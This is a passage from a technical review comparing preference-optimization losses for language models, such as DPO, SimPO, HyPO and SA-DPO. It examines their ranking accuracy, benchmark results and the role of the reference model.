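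The optimal policy under constrained preference optimization provably ranks every training pair correctly if $\lambda$ is large enough for the worst pair.

The formula gives enormous targets for real responses because their probabilities are tiny. In the worked pair, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)$ is about $10^{52}$. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.25, the target would be about $3\times10^{51}$, and the gradient weight would be 1 on every pair throughout training. Changing $\lambda$ would then make no difference to training, yet Yang and colleagues report a win rate of 26.3% at a $\lambda$ of 0.15 and 32.6% at 0.20. Their experiments probably used a smaller value, such as one based on average probabilities per token. With those averages, the worked pair's target would be about 3, and its gradient weight at a policy margin of −10 would be 0.88.

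With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, the constrained method had a win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. The differences were much larger with the deliberately worsened reference models described earlier. When Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, the constrained method scored 27.6% and DPO scored 17.2%. At 40%, the scores were 24.3% and 16.0%.

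If wrong reference rankings hurt DPO's performance, its disadvantage should grow as the reference gets worse. The results only partly fit this prediction. DPO trailed by much more with the worsened references than with the ordinary one, though a different judge scored the ordinary-reference runs. But the gap did not keep growing, going from about 10 points at 20% to 12 at 30% and 8 at 40%. The policy also starts as a copy of the worsened model, which has learned to write rejected responses. Stronger gradients would move the policy away from those responses sooner, which could improve its output even if the rankings had no effect.

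Yang and colleagues also tested HyPO's central change, which replaces negative reference margins with zero in the ordinary DPO loss. This version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method with the same judge. The comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO, so it can't confirm or contradict the gain that Yuan and colleagues found.

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a penalty that applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability:

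$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max\{0,-\Delta_\theta\}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

Here $y_g$ is the reference model's greedy-decoded response. The penalty lowers the average log-probability of $y_g$, which is outside the pair, so it doesn't directly raise the chosen response above the rejected one. The factor $\max\{0,-\Delta_\theta\}$ acts as a fixed weight in the training gradient.

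| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | With Sun's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 66.9% | 73.1% | 78.2% |

Sun doesn't report ranking accuracy, so it's unclear whether the gains came from corrected rankings. A constant penalty on wrongly ranked pairs did nearly as well on the Llama model, at 45.2%. Every version Sun tested switches the penalty off for correctly ranked pairs, so the experiments can't show whether this restriction helps.

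The weight also depends heavily on length. It would be 10 for the worked pair at a policy margin of −10, but 457.6 for the VPN pair at the start of training if its margin were the one measured with Pythia. The largest penalties therefore tend to go to prompts whose chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. Sun's Llama model wrote responses about 8% longer than DPO's, although the length-controlled win rate should remove some of the advantage of longer responses. Greedy responses can be good, and Sun doesn't settle when they should be penalized.

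### A low loss and a wrong ranking

In *Mind the Gap*, a Google Research paper, Mohri and Zhong (2026) give a theoretical argument for margins. They prove that a model can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable loss and still make ranking errors. Their result covers DPO's logistic loss and other standard losses. It concerns the score inside the loss, which for DPO is the implicit reward, so these errors are failures of reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy.

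The proof uses a pair of nearly synonymous responses that no model in the class can separate by much. Suppose the reward margin on this pair must lie between −0.01 and +0.01. The best possible loss is then 0.688. A model that gets the order wrong by the full amount has a loss of 0.698, only 0.01 higher, but its ranking error is 100%. Mohri and Zhong can make this difference in loss as small as they like by choosing responses that are harder to separate.

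Mohri and Zhong's theorem is about the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss that its model class allows. Their abstract puts this more strongly, stating that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. That isn't true of the DPO loss itself, because a wrongly ordered reward margin gives a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of wrong pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the problem disappears on a finite set of consistently labelled pairs if the model can separate all of them and scale up its outputs without limit.

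Their remedy, SA-DPO, subtracts a target from the reward margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})-\tau\,d(y^+,y^-)\big)$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the two responses differ in meaning, and $\tau$ sets the scale, so the target is larger for very different responses than for near-synonyms. The reference margin stays in the loss, so a pair can still meet its target while the policy ranks it wrongly. If the target for the worked pair were 1, the gradient weight at a policy margin of zero would be 0.269, compared with 0.119 under DPO and 0.5 under HyPO.

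Mohri and Zhong divided the UltraFeedback test pairs by how similar the responses were. On the half with more distinct responses, SA-DPO's accuracy was 79.0% and DPO's was 76.6%. On the other half, SA-DPO's was 73.4% and DPO's was 71.6%. On the most ambiguous fifth, SA-DPO reached 70.0%, compared with 65.0% for SimPO and 59.0% for DPO. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge chose SA-DPO's responses over DPO's 58.5% of the time. The prompts were in the style of MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. If there were 80 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

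In one experiment, SA-DPO pushed near-synonyms further apart than DPO did, which doesn't fit the explanation that it helps by relaxing the margin on them. On 100 such pairs, the reward margin ended at about 6.3 with SA-DPO and about 1.7 with DPO. Standard DPO has no target margin, so SA-DPO relaxes the margin only relative to a method such as SimPO, which applies the same target to every pair.

### Higher win rates without a new loss

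Changing the training data instead of the loss can raise win rates just as much. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then run DPO or SimPO as usual. They argue that early tokens matter most in generation because a poor start spoils what follows, but the usual rewards give every token the same weight. In their tests, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared early and then levelled off.

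| Starting model | DPO | DPO, equal lengths | SimPO | SimPO, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 16.9% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 33.8% |

Truncating responses also changes the margins. If the chosen response in the worked pair lost its last 30 tokens and kept the same average log-probability per token, its total log-probability would rise from −120 to −75, and the reference margin from −20 to +25. Truncation doesn't stop DPO's gradient from shrinking as the margin grows, so DPO's gain of over 11 points on both models needs another explanation, such as the greater influence of early tokens.

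The results for instruction-tuned models are mixed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, equal lengths raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%, but lowered its raw win rate from 63.3% to 58.2% and its Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%.

The baselines in these papers also vary a lot. Three groups trained DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback in broadly the same way and got these win rates:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
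|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base, DPO | 12.9% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B Base, SimPO | 20.0% | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3-8B Base, DPO | 16.9% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3-8B Base, SimPO | 28.0% | 22.0% | 30.7% |

SimPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, so its advantage on these models is fairly convincing. But Yuan and colleagues' DPO models scored higher than Meng and colleagues' SimPO models. Differences in tuning and evaluation can shift a score as much as a new loss does, so a gain of a few points in a single paper is weak evidence about rankings.

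### Why keep the reference model?

The reference model carries what the policy learned before preference training, including how to write fluent text. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show what happens in theory without it. They derive SimPO's reference-free core from an objective that rewards high entropy, or spread-out probability, instead of closeness to a reference. Its optimal policy is

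$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the entropy term. This policy always ranks the higher-reward response first, but it also treats every string of equal reward as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. For one good response to get half of the probability, its reward would have to exceed the gibberish's by about $541\alpha$. Under the RLHF optimum, the reference model has already made the gibberish extremely unlikely.

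SimPO's objective includes length normalisation and a target margin. Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small in practice, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They warn that without a penalty on this divergence, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

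Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in online reinforcement learning, using Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three model sizes quickly over-optimised, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. At lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved about as much without the entropy term as with it. These were single runs of online training, where the policy can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model. SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the results are a reason for caution about reference-free objectives but do not show that SimPO itself is unstable.

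The reference also offers some protection against bad labels, which HyPO partly gives up by keeping the gradient strong. With many votes on each pair, HyPO would keep some of this protection. Whenever a rater votes for the response that the reference prefers, the reference margin counts as +20 for that vote, and HyPO leaves it in place. Minimising each loss over all the votes, with a beta of 0.1, gives these policy margins:

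| Share preferring the chosen response | DPO | HyPO | DPO loss without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −31.0 | −27.8 | −11.0 |
| 51% | −19.6 | −9.3 | +0.4 |
| 75% | −9.0 | +7.8 | +11.0 |
| 90% | +2.0 | +21.0 | +22.0 |

DPO reverses the reference model's ranking of a pair only if more than 88% of raters disagree with it. HyPO requires about 64%, and a loss without the reference model requires only a majority. When each pair has only one label, the reference model may be the only other evidence about which response is better.

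How closely the model should be tied to the reference depends on the reference's quality. In the Mistral-7B Base experiments, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller beta, which loosens the tie, could raise the win rate. They suspect that a strict tie doesn't help when the reference is weak. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger starting point, a beta as large as 10 worked better.

### Stronger references and fresh pairs

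Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change the reference model. A stronger reference makes fewer ranking mistakes, although the SimPO-trained one described earlier still made many. TR-DPO instead updates the reference during training so that it follows the policy. It beat standard DPO by an average of 5.8 points across the four scores used in the HyPO ablation, compared with 4.7 points for HyPO's change alone.

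Updating the reference can reverse a ranking that one round of DPO would leave wrong. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the chosen response in the worked pair, and a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference and trains again. When beta is 0.1, each round adds 11 nats to the margin, which goes from −20 to −9 and then to +2. However, the policy can move further from the original model with every round, which removes part of the protection the reference was meant to provide.

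Another option is to train on fresh pairs sampled from the starting model. For their Instruct experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from that model, then used a separate preference model to pick the best and worst. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was smaller in these experiments than in the Base ones, at 1.2 points instead of 7.5 on Llama-3-8B and 4.7 instead of 6.2 on Mistral-7B. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed. The two sets of experiments also used different starting models, so the fresh pairs may not explain the smaller lead on Arena-Hard.

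Sampling training pairs from the model doesn't make it rank them correctly. Yang and colleagues used pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, and for 45.5% of the pairs, even the optimal policy would not have preferred the chosen response. Newly sampled pairs can still improve a model's writing, because they train it on the kind of text it produces.
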